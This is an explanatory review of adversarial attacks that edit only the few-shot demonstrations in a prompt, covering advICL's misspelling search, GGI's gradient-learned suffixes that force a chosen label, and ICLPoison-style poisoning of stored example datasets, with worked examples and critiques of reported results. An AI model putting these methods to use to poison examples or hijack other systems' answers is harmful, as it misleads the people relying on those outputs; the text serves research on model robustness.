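# Adversarial changes to in-context demonstrations that alter a language model's answer to an unchanged input

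## What does it mean to attack only the demonstrations in a prompt?

In-context learning means giving a language model a task by putting a few solved examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. The model continues the text, and the examples make one kind of continuation more likely than others. Each solved example, called a demonstration, consists of an input text and its label. A prompt with eight demonstrations is an "8-shot" prompt.

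The prompt below has two demonstrations. It follows the layout that *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used for SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled Positive or Negative. The first review comes from that paper, and the other two are invented.

```
Choose sentiment from Positive or Negative.

Review: i had to look away - this was god awful .
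Sentiment: Negative

Review: a warm and very funny film with a cast to match .
Sentiment: Positive

Review: the story never quite finds its feet .
Sentiment:
```

The model's next word is its answer, which should be "Negative". An ordinary adversarial attack would change the last review, the test input. A demonstration attack changes only the wording of the two solved reviews. It leaves their labels, the test input, the instruction in the first line, and the fixed words "Review" and "Sentiment" as they were. The attacker might misspell "awful" as "awfull", replace "funny" with "amusing", or add a stray word to the end of each solved review. The attack succeeds if the model now answers "Positive". Because the test input hasn't changed, its correct label is still "Negative".

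### The set-up in symbols

Let I be the instruction, xᵢ and yᵢ the text and label of demonstration number i, and s the template, meaning the fixed wording that turns a text and a label into a block of the prompt. With N demonstrations, the demonstration set is

```
C = { s(x₁, y₁), s(x₂, y₂), …, s(x_N, y_N) }
```

and the whole prompt is I, then C, then s(x_test, _), which is the test input in the same template with the label left blank.

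In a classification experiment the model does not get to write freely. A language model gives a score to every token it could produce next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The experimenter looks only at the scores of the label words and takes the highest:

```
prediction = argmax over labels c in Y of  f( V(c) | I, C, s(x_test, _) )
```

Here f is the model, Y is the list of labels, and V is a small lookup that assigns a token to each label. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Negative" into "Neg" and "ative", so Wang and colleagues put a space in front of the word to avoid the split. Because the prediction depends on comparing label scores, the attacker only needs to raise one label's score above another's and doesn't have to make the model write anything odd.

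The attacked prompt has the same form, with a perturbed demonstration set in the middle:

```
C′ = { s(x₁ + δ₁, y₁), s(x₂ + δ₂, y₂), …, s(x_N + δ_N, y_N) }
```

The plus sign stands for any edit to the text, and every yᵢ is unchanged. Each edit δᵢ must stay within a budget. Wang and colleagues require each altered text to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its original, measured on sentence embeddings. These are vectors that a separate model computes so that sentences of similar meaning lie close together. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, instead allow five changed words, five changed characters or five extra tokens per text.

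An edit can stay within the budget and still make the old label wrong. If a word swap reverses the sense of a review labelled "Positive", the demonstration becomes mislabelled, and the attack is no longer about wording alone. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines a strictly label-preserving edit as one for which g(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ, where g is the rule that gives each text its correct label. The paper also objects that some earlier work on demonstrations changed the meaning of a text but kept its label. This concern arises often with word swaps and rarely with misspellings.

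### What the attacker wants, sees and may change

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label. Wang and colleagues look for edits that minimise the model's probability for the true label of the test input. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label beforehand. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, choose a target label y_T and minimise −log P(y_T | I, C′, s(x_test, _)), which raises that label's probability. With two labels and a single test input, the two goals coincide because only one label is wrong. They differ over many inputs. Zhou and colleagues want every review to be labelled "positive", including those that are already positive, so a perfect targeted attack still leaves half of a balanced test set correctly labelled.

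Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. With black-box access they see only its outputs, which in these papers means the scores of the next token, more than an ordinary user of a chat service gets. With white-box access they have the weights and can compute gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the output. An attacker without the target model's weights can develop edits on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and hope they also work on the target. He et al. did this to attack GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they could reach only through a paid interface, using the open model Llama2-7B as the surrogate.

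Then there is the test input. If the attacker minimises the probability of its true label, as in the basic attack of Wang and colleagues, they must know both the input and the right answer to it. That is a lot to know. But people reuse demonstrations, putting the same few in front of many inputs, and so an attacker can also search for edits that mislead the model on inputs they have never seen. The main published attacks combine these options differently:

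| Attack | Goal | Access | Test input | Change to the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| advICL (2023) | any wrong label | next-token scores | known | misspellings, word swaps |
| T-advICL (2023) | any wrong label | next-token scores | unknown; tuned on a small sample of others | misspellings, word swaps |
| GGI (2023) | one label chosen in advance | weights and gradients | any input, same target label | added suffixes |
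| ICLPoison (2024) | lower accuracy overall | hidden states of the victim or of a surrogate | unknown; a dummy text stands in | synonyms, changed characters or suffixes |

The first two come from Wang and colleagues, GGI from Zhou and colleagues, and ICLPoison from He and colleagues. A hidden state is the vector that one layer of the model computes for a token. All four attacks target text classification, though GGI also has a version for harmful requests. *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea to models that work on program code.

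These attacks work only if the attacker can change somebody else's demonstrations. He and colleagues consider a system that draws its examples from a stored dataset. The attacker controls part of that dataset, such as the reviews of one brand, but doesn't know the model, the template or the number of examples in each prompt. An attacker could use a public collection of labelled examples in the same way. In Zhou and colleagues' work, the attacker is a model publisher who adds suffixes to demonstrations on the system's side of the prompt, where users do not see them. When a prompt circulates among users, anyone who wrote it or can edit it also controls the demonstrations for inputs that other people supply later. Wang and colleagues call for safe ways to store, retrieve and verify demonstration data, a recommendation that applies to both stored datasets and shared prompts.

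These scenarios are hypothetical, and the experiments use research datasets. The publisher scenario seems to give the weakest reason for subtle wording changes, because someone who controls the weights and the hidden part of the prompt could rewrite the instruction, falsify the labels or alter the model itself. Small edits that keep the labels correct make more sense when another person checks the examples and would notice a review that praises a film but is labeled "Negative".

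Several related attacks are easily confused with this one. A wrong-label attack leaves the texts intact but pairs them with false answers; He and colleagues use random labels of this kind as a comparison. A backdoor attack plants a trigger phrase and works only when that phrase also appears in the test input, which Zhou and colleagues cite as the practical weakness of such attacks. Hiding an instruction in the test input, such as ending a review with an order to answer "Positive", changes the input rather than the demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues also call their own method a "prompt injection", but it injects a few tokens into the demonstrations. The reverse case pairs clean demonstrations with a perturbed test input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies whether a model pretrained on adversarial examples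 can resist such inputs on new tasks.

### Attack success rate

Two accuracies describe the outcome of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs the model labels correctly with unaltered demonstrations, and attack accuracy is the share it labels correctly with perturbed ones. The attack success rate, or ASR, combines them: of the predictions that were correct to begin with, it is the share that the attack makes wrong. If the attacker leaves alone the inputs that the model already gets wrong, then

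```
ASR = (clean accuracy − attack accuracy) / clean accuracy
```

Wang and colleagues attacked LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, on SST-2 with eight demonstrations. Clean accuracy was 92.2% and attack accuracy 40.2%. Out of 1,000 test inputs, then, the model labelled 922 correctly before the attack and 402 after it. It lost 520, and 520 / 922 is 56.4%. (The paper gives 56.42%; the small difference may come from averaging over five random draws of demonstrations.)

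With a single demonstration, the same model's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 40.0%, an ASR of 41.9%. After the attack, both prompts give about 40% accuracy, which is worse than a coin toss, but the 8-shot prompt's ASR is more than 14 points higher because it started with more correct answers. Attack accuracy is the better measure of how well a system works under attack. The ASR is better for comparing two attacks on the same prompt, because the starting accuracy is the same.

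The abbreviation also means different things in different papers. Zhou and colleagues report their main classification results as separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews, which suits an attack that always pushes towards "positive". They give a formula for attack success rate only for their experiment on harmful requests, where it is the share of requests that the model does not refuse and is not divided by a clean score. He and colleagues report plain accuracy before and after the attack.

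### Adversarial text before demonstrations

Attacks on the test input are much older than attacks on demonstrations. Researchers were already studying ways to evade simple spam filters in 2004, according to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). Later work on image classifiers popularized adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong prediction. Text is harder to attack than images because a changed letter is visible and a changed word may change the meaning, whereas a pixel can be shifted by an amount nobody notices.

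HotFlip is a white-box method for attacking classifiers that read text letter by letter. It estimates how much replacing letter a with letter b at some position would raise the model's loss (its measure of error) by subtracting the derivative of the loss with respect to a from the derivative with respect to b. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap, so the attacker doesn't have to try each one. Changing "mood" to "mooP", for example, moved a news item about Soweto from the label World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech at 95%. With a search over several edits, the method fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the test items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. The edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. Swapping whole words was much less effective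 when replacements had to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech: one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) also covered black-box access and attacked commercial services. It uses five edits, which turn "foolish" into "f oolish" (an inserted space), "folish" (a deleted letter), "fooilsh" (two letters swapped), "fo0lish" (a lookalike character) or "silly" (a neighbouring word). On IMDB film reviews, the method succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's text classifiers. Li and colleagues also ran into the label problem described above, because the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some word embeddings was "better", so they switched to embeddings that keep such opposites apart.

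They attributed the effect of misspellings to the fixed dictionaries that classifiers used at the time. Any word outside the dictionary became the same "unknown" vector, so one wrong letter could erase an important word. Misspelling attacks have carried over to large language models, but this explanation does not apply to those models because their tokenizers break any string into pieces that are in their vocabulary.

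In *TextAttack* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues rebuilt 16 such attacks in one software library from four interchangeable parts: a goal that defines success, constraints on which edits are valid, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that chooses among them. In their opening example, taken from an earlier attack, a sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" Positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" Negative with 100% confidence. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same four-part scheme and describes edits to individual tokens as the predominant kind of text attack.

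All of these methods changed the text that the model had to classify. Wang and colleagues built advICL inside TextAttack, using letter and word edits like those in TextBugger. They added a mask that blocks edits everywhere except in the texts of the demonstrations. They also replaced the usual similarity check on the whole text with a separate check for each demonstration, because one badly altered demonstration may barely lower the overall similarity of a long prompt.

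## How does an attacker find misspellings and word swaps that flip a prediction?

advICL finds its edits by trial and error. The attacker has no gradients, only the scores that the model gives to the label words. They change one word in a demonstration, run the whole prompt through the model again, and check whether the score of the correct label has dropped. Wang and colleagues write the goal as

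```
minimise over δ₁ … δ_N   L( f(I, C′, s(x_test, _)), y_test )
```

where L is the probability of the true label y_test and the other symbols mean what they did before. Nobody could try every combination. With 300 words in the demonstrations and four possible edits for each, there are 5³⁰⁰ versions of the prompt. advICL uses a greedy search instead, which takes the best available step each time and never revisits it.

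1. **Rank the words.** Delete one word from the demonstrations, run the model, and record how far the true label's score falls. Put the word back and do the same with the next one. The importance of a word w is

```
D_w = score(y_test | C) − score(y_test | C without w)
```

2. **Try four edits.** Take the word with the highest D_w and make four altered versions of it: one with an extra character, one with a character missing, one with characters swapped, and one with another word in its place. Run the model on each and keep the version that gives the true label the lowest score.
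3. **Check the similarity.** Compare the altered demonstration with its original, using the sentence embeddings described earlier.
4. **Check the answer.** If the model now gives a different label, stop. If it doesn't, leave the edit in place and go back to step 2 with the next word in the ranking.

The attacker ranks the words only once, on the clean prompt, so the order may be out of date after a few edits. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no harmful edits exist, because a more thorough search under the same limits might have found some.

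The paper's prose and pseudocode differ in two ways. In the prose, the attacker picks the most damaging edit that respects the similarity limit, and gives up after an unspecified maximum number of iterations. In the pseudocode, the attacker picks the most damaging edit first and abandons the whole attack if that edit breaks the limit. There is also no iteration limit, so the attack can run until the word list is exhausted. If the experiments followed the pseudocode exactly, some attacks ended earlier than necessary, and the reported success rates understate what the method can do.

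### A worked round, and the cost in queries

The numbers in this example are invented. The prompt has the two film reviews from the previous section, and its test input is "the story never quite finds its feet". Suppose the model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.62 and "Positive" 0.38. The attacker skips very common words such as "the" and "was", which leaves nine words to rank. Deleting "awful" lowers the probability of "Negative" to 0.53, so the importance of "awful" is 0.09. Deleting "funny" lowers it to 0.57 (importance 0.05) and deleting "warm" lowers it to 0.60 (importance 0.02), while deleting "film" raises it to 0.63 (importance −0.01). The other five words rank between "warm" and "film" in importance.

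The attacker starts with "awful", keeps the best edit, and moves on to "funny":

| Edit | "awful" becomes | P(Negative) | "funny" becomes | P(Negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a character | awfull | 0.58 | funnny | 0.53 |
| Delete a character | awfl | 0.56 | funy | 0.51 |
| Swap two characters | **awufl** | **0.54** | **fnuny** | **0.47** |
| Swap the word | dreadful | 0.61 | amusing | 0.55 |

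With "awful" misspelled as "awufl", the model still answers "Negative", with probability 0.54. Misspelling "funny" as "fnuny" as well lowers that to 0.47 and raises "Positive" to 0.53, so the attack succeeds. It took 18 runs of the model: one on the clean prompt, nine for the deletions, and four trials for each of the two words.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many queries a real attack takes, but their algorithm allows a rough estimate. They print one prompt from DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopaedia entries sorted into 14 topics, and its four demonstrations total about 150 words. Eight demonstrations of that length would have about 300 words. Ranking those words takes about 300 queries, and each word the attacker then tries to edit takes four more. The total is a little over 310 if three edits are enough, and about 1,500 if the attacker works through the whole list. Eight film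 reviews of ten words each would need between about 90 and 400 queries. Skipping common words and ranking each repeated word only once would lower all of these figures.

The attacker has to repeat the search for every new test input, so flipping 100 answers on DBpedia could take between 31,000 and 150,000 queries. Wang and colleagues list the time this takes as a limitation of their method and leave a more efficient one to future work.

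### Keeping the edits inside the demonstrations

advICL uses a mask to restrict its edits to the demonstration texts. Without the mask, the search would probably edit the test input first, because those words affect the answer most directly, and the result would be an ordinary adversarial attack. Other constraints prevent the search from changing the same word twice or changing very common words.

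advICL checks similarity separately for each demonstration because a check on the whole prompt can miss a large change to one of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that a prompt's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its eight demonstrations, and that those eight vectors are of equal length and at right angles to each other. If an attacker replaces one demonstration with an unrelated text, whose embedding has the same length and is at right angles to all eight, the cosine similarity between the old and new prompts is 7/8, or 0.875, which passes a threshold of 0.8. The similarity between the old demonstration and its replacement is zero, so a separate check rejects it. Real embeddings don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the longer the prompt, the less any one demonstration affects the overall embedding. advICL also compares each altered text with the clean original, not with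 the previous altered version, so small changes can't add up unnoticed.

(The paper's text gives the limit as a cosine similarity of 0.8, whereas its table of settings lists an "angular" metric with the same threshold. On the usual definition of angular similarity, 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees and a cosine of about 0.81, so the difference hardly matters.)

Even a separate limit can let a mislabelled demonstration through. Qiu and colleagues reversed the sentiment of SST-2 reviews with edits such as changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and the edited reviews still had an average cosine similarity of 0.919 to the originals. Wang and colleagues may have used a different encoder, but a threshold of 0.8 looks too low to catch such a reversal. Some of the successful word swaps may therefore have worked partly by making a label wrong.

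### From "Athlete" to "Artist"

The paper's main illustration is an attack on LLaMA-7B with a DBpedia prompt. The four demonstrations are about a river in Romania, a plant from Madagascar, a species of frog, and a record by an American indie rock band. The test input is a short biography of David Brightwell, a former professional footballer. When the demonstrations are unaltered, the model answers "Athlete" with 89% confidence.

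One small edit changes one occurrence of "River" to "Rievr" in the river article, another alters the word "plant" in the article about the plant, and a third misspells the surname of a musician in the band. The model then labels the footballer "Artist" with 48% confidence.

None of the four demonstrations is about a person's profession or has the label "Athlete" or "Artist", so the attack didn't work by corrupting an example that taught the model what an athlete is. The search kept whatever edits lowered the score of "Athlete", so the musician's name wasn't chosen to push the model towards "Artist". That was simply the label that ended up with the highest score. The model's confidence in it is 48%, much lower than its confidence in the original answer.

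Wang and colleagues don't compare their search with random misspellings, either for this example or for their main results. If three random misspellings in the same prompt also often flipped the answer, the search would add little and the model would simply be fragile.

### Success rates with eight demonstrations

Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019; LLaMA-7B, from 2023; and Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMA-7B trained further on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Besides DBpedia and SST-2, they used TREC, where the model classifies questions by the type of answer they call for (six types, including number, place and person), and RTE, where it predicts whether a statement follows from a short passage. For each test input they drew the demonstrations at random from the training set, and they averaged the results over five draws.

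The table gives clean accuracy, then attack accuracy, then the ASR in brackets, all in percent and all with eight demonstrations:

| Dataset | GPT2-XL | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14 labels) | 60.4 → 0.4 (99.4) | 77.8 → 1.8 (97.7) | 41.4 → 1.6 (96.1) |
| SST-2 (2 labels) | 62.6 → 11.2 (82.2) | 92.2 → 40.2 (56.4) | 82.8 → 27.4 (67.1) |
| TREC (6 labels) | 31.4 → 7.4 (76.1) | 58.4 → 5.4 (90.8) | 38.6 → 8.0 (79.4) |
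| RTE (2 labels) | 57.8 → 1.4 (97.7) | 61.8 → 0.0 (100.0) | 68.2 → 0.6 (99.1) |

The ASRs are very high, but several are for models that could barely do the task before the attack. The clearest case is LLaMA-7B on RTE, where the ASR was 100% but clean accuracy was only 61.8%, and guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right. A model like that often gives "True" and "False" nearly equal probability, so a small change can flip its answer. The lowest ASR in the table, 56.4%, is for LLaMA-7B on SST-2, the combination with the highest clean accuracy.

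Weak models can't be the whole explanation, though. On DBpedia, LLaMA-7B chose the correct label out of 14 77.8% of the time, far above chance, and the attack still reduced its accuracy to 1.8%.

The prompt template also affects how often the attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with a bare template that drops the instruction and the words "Review" and "Sentiment", leaving only each sentence and its label. LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.6%, and its accuracy under attack fell from 40.2% to 9.8%, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 56.4% to 87.1%. Vicuna-7B's clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 55.8%, and its accuracy under attack fell from 27.4% to 3.4%. Wang and colleagues interpret the high ASRs under both templates as a sign that the attack is stable. I think the figures also show that the ASR depends on the prompt as much as on the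 model, since removing one line of instruction and two words per example raised LLaMA-7B's ASR by about 30 points.

### The attacker knows the question and the answer

advICL can reduce accuracy to 0% on a task with two labels because it searches for edits separately for each test input. Every query in the search contains the test input, and every score is the score of that input's true label. If the edits only made the demonstrations useless, the model would be guessing and would still get about half the answers right.

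An attacker can do without the true label more easily than without the input. An attack counts as a success only if the model was right to begin with, and in those cases the model's first answer is the true label. An attacker who just wants to change the answer, right or wrong, could run the same search using that first answer in place of the label. The input has no such substitute, so Wang and colleagues built T-advICL to avoid needing it.

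The results are also limited because the demonstrations were chosen at random, while many systems use a retriever, a program that finds stored examples similar to the test input and adds them to the prompt. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the robustness of such systems to adversarial attack as unclear and little studied.

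### Other attacks on the wording

In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Fooling GPT with Adversarial In-Context Examples for Text Classification*, Ranjan, Sun and colleagues (2023) also use optimisation to choose small changes to the examples in a classification prompt. They call their method the first to attack few-shot examples in text classification, although Wang and colleagues had posted advICL in May of that year. They report a performance loss of "up to 50%" without distorting the meaning of the examples. This could mean 50 percentage points or half of the original accuracy, so a model that starts at 60% could fall to 10% or 30%. Either way, the figure is the largest loss they found, not a typical one. It supports the general finding that small edits to demonstrations can seriously reduce performance, but it can't be compared with the ASRs in the table above.

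Most later work no longer tries to flip the answer to one known input. ICLPoison (He and colleagues) still uses synonyms and changed characters, but chooses them for their effect on the model's hidden states. *BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) manipulates the first few examples in a prompt to influence the answers to a range of later inputs. Qiu and colleagues cite BAM-ICL as a case where the edits change the meaning that the task depends on but leave the old label in place, which would make it a different kind of attack from a misspelling.

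The closest thing to a test of wording changes on 2026 models comes from Qiu and colleagues, who did not search for changes that flip predictions. They replaced SST-2 demonstrations with the sentiment-reversed versions described above and corrected the labels to match. When they replaced all 32 demonstrations, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, while that of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models hardly changed. This is encouraging for users of large new models, but it is little evidence of how well those models would resist advICL. Qiu and colleagues used one set of replacements for every input, and an attacker who can make a few hundred queries for a single input has a much easier task.

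## How do learned suffixes force a chosen label?

advICL has to search again for every new test input, and it accepts whichever wrong label comes up. GGI (greedy gradient-guided injection), which Zhou and colleagues first posted in 2023 and revised in May 2025, does its searching once. The attacker picks a label, say "positive", and looks for one or two extra tokens to put at the end of each demonstration's text. With the right tokens in place, the model gives that label to nearly every review that follows.

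Two of the suffixes that came out of the sentiment experiments were "NULL" and "Remove". Attached to the film reviews used earlier, they would look like this:

```
Review: i had to look away - this was god awful . NULL
Sentiment: Negative

Review: a warm and very funny film with a cast to match . Remove
Sentiment: Positive
```

Both labels are still correct, but GGI has no similarity check like advICL's. It limits only the number of tokens it adds, so it could add "wonderful" to a bad review.

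### The objective

The attacker tunes the suffixes on a training query, a review x_q whose true label is not the target label y_T. The objective is the targeted one given earlier, with x_q in place of the test input:

```
minimise over δ₁ … δ_N   −log P( y_T | I, C′, s(x_q, _) )
```

where δᵢ is the suffix of demonstration i. The quantity being minimised, the loss, is 0 when the model is certain of the target label. It is 0.69 when the model gives that label a probability of 50% and 2.3 at 10%.

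To force the label "positive", the attacker tunes the suffixes on negative reviews. Zhou and colleagues used two training queries for each set of film reviews and four for news articles. They then measured the effect on 1,000 other film reviews.

### The search

LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With eight demonstrations and one extra token on each, there are about 10³⁶ possible sets of suffixes. GGI covers a tiny part of that space, in rounds:

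1. Put a starting suffix on every demonstration.
2. Run the model on the prompt once forwards and once backwards. This gives a gradient for each suffix position, and from it an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
3. List the k most promising tokens for each position and pool the lists.
4. Draw a random batch of b candidates from the pool, run the model with each one, and record the actual loss. The random draw varies the candidates so that the search is less likely to get stuck.
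5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for T rounds in all.

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 100 and b is 50. With eight positions, each round narrows 256,000 possible single swaps to 800 and tests 50 of them on the model.

Step 4 is necessary because the estimates in step 2 can be badly wrong. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the gradient g gives the slope of the loss at the current token's embedding. If a is the current token and b a possible replacement, then

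```
loss with b − loss with a  ≈  (e_b − e_a) · g
```

The term for e_a is the same for every replacement, so ranking the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per token. This is HotFlip's estimate, applied to tokens instead of characters. It is reliable very close to e_a, but no other token's embedding is that close, and the loss may curve upwards between e_a and the replacement. The estimate also assumes that the other suffixes stay the same.

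In an example round with invented numbers, the training query is "the story never quite finds its feet". The model gives the label "Positive" a probability of 0.38, so the loss is 0.97.

| Token tried as a suffix | Loss the gradient predicts | Loss when the model runs | P(Positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.35 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Remove | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| For | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The gradient ranks "Location" first, but adding it makes the attack worse. Running the model shows that "Remove" is the best of the three, and adding it is enough to change the answer.

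*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses the same two stages to raise a model's error on a passage. At each position, it shortlists 50 tokens by gradient and then tries them directly. It also keeps the current token among the options, so the loss can never move in the wrong direction. GGI's pseudocode doesn't guarantee this, because a random batch may contain nothing better than the current suffixes. This seems to matter little in practice, since the loss that Zhou and colleagues plot for GPT2-XL falls quickly and steadily to its minimum.

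### Results with eight demonstrations

Given eight clean SST-2 demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, correctly classified 97.4% of positive reviews and 81.0% of negative ones. With GGI's suffixes, it labelled every review positive, so accuracy was 100% on positive reviews and 0.0% on negative ones.

Zhou and colleagues compared GGI with three other searches. Square, adapted from an attack on image classifiers, repeatedly picks some positions, samples new tokens for them, and keeps those that give the lowest loss, with no gradients. Greedy searches the vocabulary for the token that lowers the loss most at each step, also without gradients. The TextAttack baseline misspells words in the demonstrations by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The table gives accuracy on positive reviews, then on negative reviews, for five older models on the same task:

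| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-6.7B | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.6 / 69.0 | 77.8 / 93.0 | 94.6 / 82.6 | 82.7 / 92.4 | 95.8 / 90.0 |
| Square | 99.4 / 11.0 | 99.6 / 29.0 | 94.0 / 83.8 | 98.0 / 56.4 | 97.8 / 85.4 |
| Greedy | 100 / 0.2 | 100 / 2.0 | 94.6 / 80.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |
| TextAttack | 99.6 / 21.6 | 91.6 / 89.4 | 94.2 / 80.6 | 99.8 / 8.8 | 97.5 / 87.6 |
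| GGI | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.2 | 100 / 0.8 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |

GGI works on all five models. Zhou and colleagues also write that the baselines fail to manipulate larger models such as LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, and for Greedy their own figures contradict this: it did exactly as well as GGI on both. With eight demonstrations and two labels, Vicuna-7B is the only model on which the gradient made a large difference. (GGI's lead over Greedy is wider in some of the 2-shot and 4-shot prompts.)

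The baselines may also be weaker than they need to be. Zhou and colleagues report that the loss under Greedy sometimes rose during the search, so this version must sometimes have accepted a worse token instead of keeping only improvements. The TextAttack row stands in for advICL but uses one kind of edit, while advICL used four. TextAttack left Vicuna-7B at about 87% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of review, whereas Wang and colleagues' own attack, tuned to each test input, reduced the same model's accuracy to 27.4%. The two experiments also worded the instruction differently.

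The table includes no random suffixes for comparison. *How Perturbations Propagate* pairs every token that its attack changes with a random token in the same position, which separates the effect of the search from the effect of putting any odd word there. Square's results on Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-13B suggest that arbitrary tokens do little to those two models, since even a trial-and-error search had little effect on them. A random control would be more informative for GPT2-XL, which nearly every method attacked successfully.

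### One answer for every input

For 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, the LLaMA-3.1-8B figures give 487 + 405 = 892 correct answers with clean demonstrations. Under attack, the model labels every review "positive", so it gets only the 500 positive reviews right. The attack corrects the 13 positive reviews that the model had misclassified and turns 405 correct answers into wrong ones. The attack success rate, as defined earlier, is therefore 405/892, or 45%, even though the attack achieves 100% on the attacker's own measure, the share of reviews labelled "positive".

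advICL lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy on SST-2 to 40.2%, whereas GGI would leave the same model at 50% on a balanced set. By this measure advICL seems the stronger attack, but it needed a separate search for every review.

The two attacks would suit different attackers. Someone who wants one particular review misread, and can see it in advance, only needs to flip that answer. Someone who wants a product to look well liked would benefit from a model that answers "positive" to everything, and doesn't need to know the reviews in advance. The suffixes may also work on demonstrations other than those they were learned on, since Zhou and colleagues report success after moving them. But a system that never answers "negative" is easy to catch by looking at a batch of its answers, while single flips scattered among correct answers are hard to spot.

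### Four labels are harder than two

AG's News is a collection of news articles in four topics: world, sports, business and technology. Zhou and colleagues chose "tech" as the target. If the attack worked perfectly, accuracy would be 100% on technology articles and zero on the rest, or 25% overall on a balanced set. With eight demonstrations, GPT2-XL reached exactly that point. LLaMA-7B did not:

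| LLaMA-7B, 8 shots | World | Sports | Business | Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6 | 97.4 | 78.2 | 61.0 |
| Square | 94.4 | 98.0 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| Greedy | 89.6 | 100 | 68.4 | 73.6 |
| TextAttack | 95.2 | 96.0 | 39.2 | 24.8 |
| GGI | 29.6 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

The paper describes GGI as reducing accuracy on the other topics "to nearly 0" on both models. That is true of business articles, but LLaMA-7B still labelled more than half of the sports articles correctly, and its average accuracy over the four topics was 46.4%. Business articles may have been more vulnerable because they are closer to technology. An article about a new computer could reasonably carry either label, while a report on a football match is harder to pass off as technology.

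This experiment is stronger evidence for using gradients than the sentiment one. Greedy matched GGI on LLaMA-7B when there were two labels, but here it changed few articles' labels to "tech". With four labels, the target has to score higher than three other labels instead of one, and suffixes that achieve this are presumably rarer and harder to find by trial and error.

### Do the suffixes work by diverting attention?

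When a language model produces a word, it computes attention weights that set how much information it takes from each earlier token. Zhou and colleagues attribute their results to the suffixes drawing these weights away from the relevant text. Their evidence is a pair of attention maps, made with LLaMA-7B on one SST-2 example. In the attacked prompt, the tokens with the largest weights when the model produces the label are "NULL" and "Remove".

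The paper's appendix describes diverted attention as "a possible mechanism", but its abstract and conclusion state without qualification that the attack works this way. The same unqualified claim appears in the abstract of a related master's thesis, *Hijacking Large Language Models Via Adversarial Incontext Learning* (2024), by Qiang, one of the paper's two lead authors.

One pair of maps isn't enough to support that claim. The maps show where LLaMA-7B attended during a successful attack, but it might attend just as strongly to any word that looks out of place, including words that don't change its answer. Maps for random suffixes, or for learned ones that failed, would show whether attention to the suffix is correlated with success. A direct test of cause would be to block the model's attention to the suffix tokens and check whether its answer returns to "negative".

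Diverted attention would explain why a model stops using the review, but not why it then answers "positive". These models may default to "positive" when the demonstrations are damaged, and the sentiment results can't rule this out because every attack targeted "positive". The OPT-6.7B result is mild evidence against this, since the model leaned towards "negative" with clean demonstrations and GGI still shifted it completely to "positive". Repeating the attack with "negative" as the target would be a simple way to test for such a default.

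The closest thing to an experiment on the mechanism is a test of a defence. Zhou and colleagues added as many clean demonstrations as there were attacked ones, either before or after them. They argue that the model attends mostly to the front of the demonstrations, so clean ones should help more when they come first. On SST-2, the attack's success rate against LLaMA-7B fell from 100% to 49.1% with the clean demonstrations in front, but only to 98.3% with them behind.

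The rates in this experiment match the share of all reviews that the model labels "positive", whether or not the label is correct. For OPT-6.7B with four demonstrations, 98.4% of positive reviews and 98.0% of negative ones got that label, and the average, 98.2%, is the reported rate. A perfect classifier would score 50% on this measure on a balanced set, so LLaMA-7B, at 49.1%, had more or less recovered from the attack.

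The effect of position is consistent with the attention explanation, but also with others. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so its computations for the attacked demonstrations depend on the text before them but not on the text after. Adding text in front may therefore disrupt suffixes that were tuned without it, whatever role attention plays. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. For OPT-6.7B, the rate fell from 98.2% to 44.9% with clean demonstrations in front and to 52.5% with them behind, a small difference.

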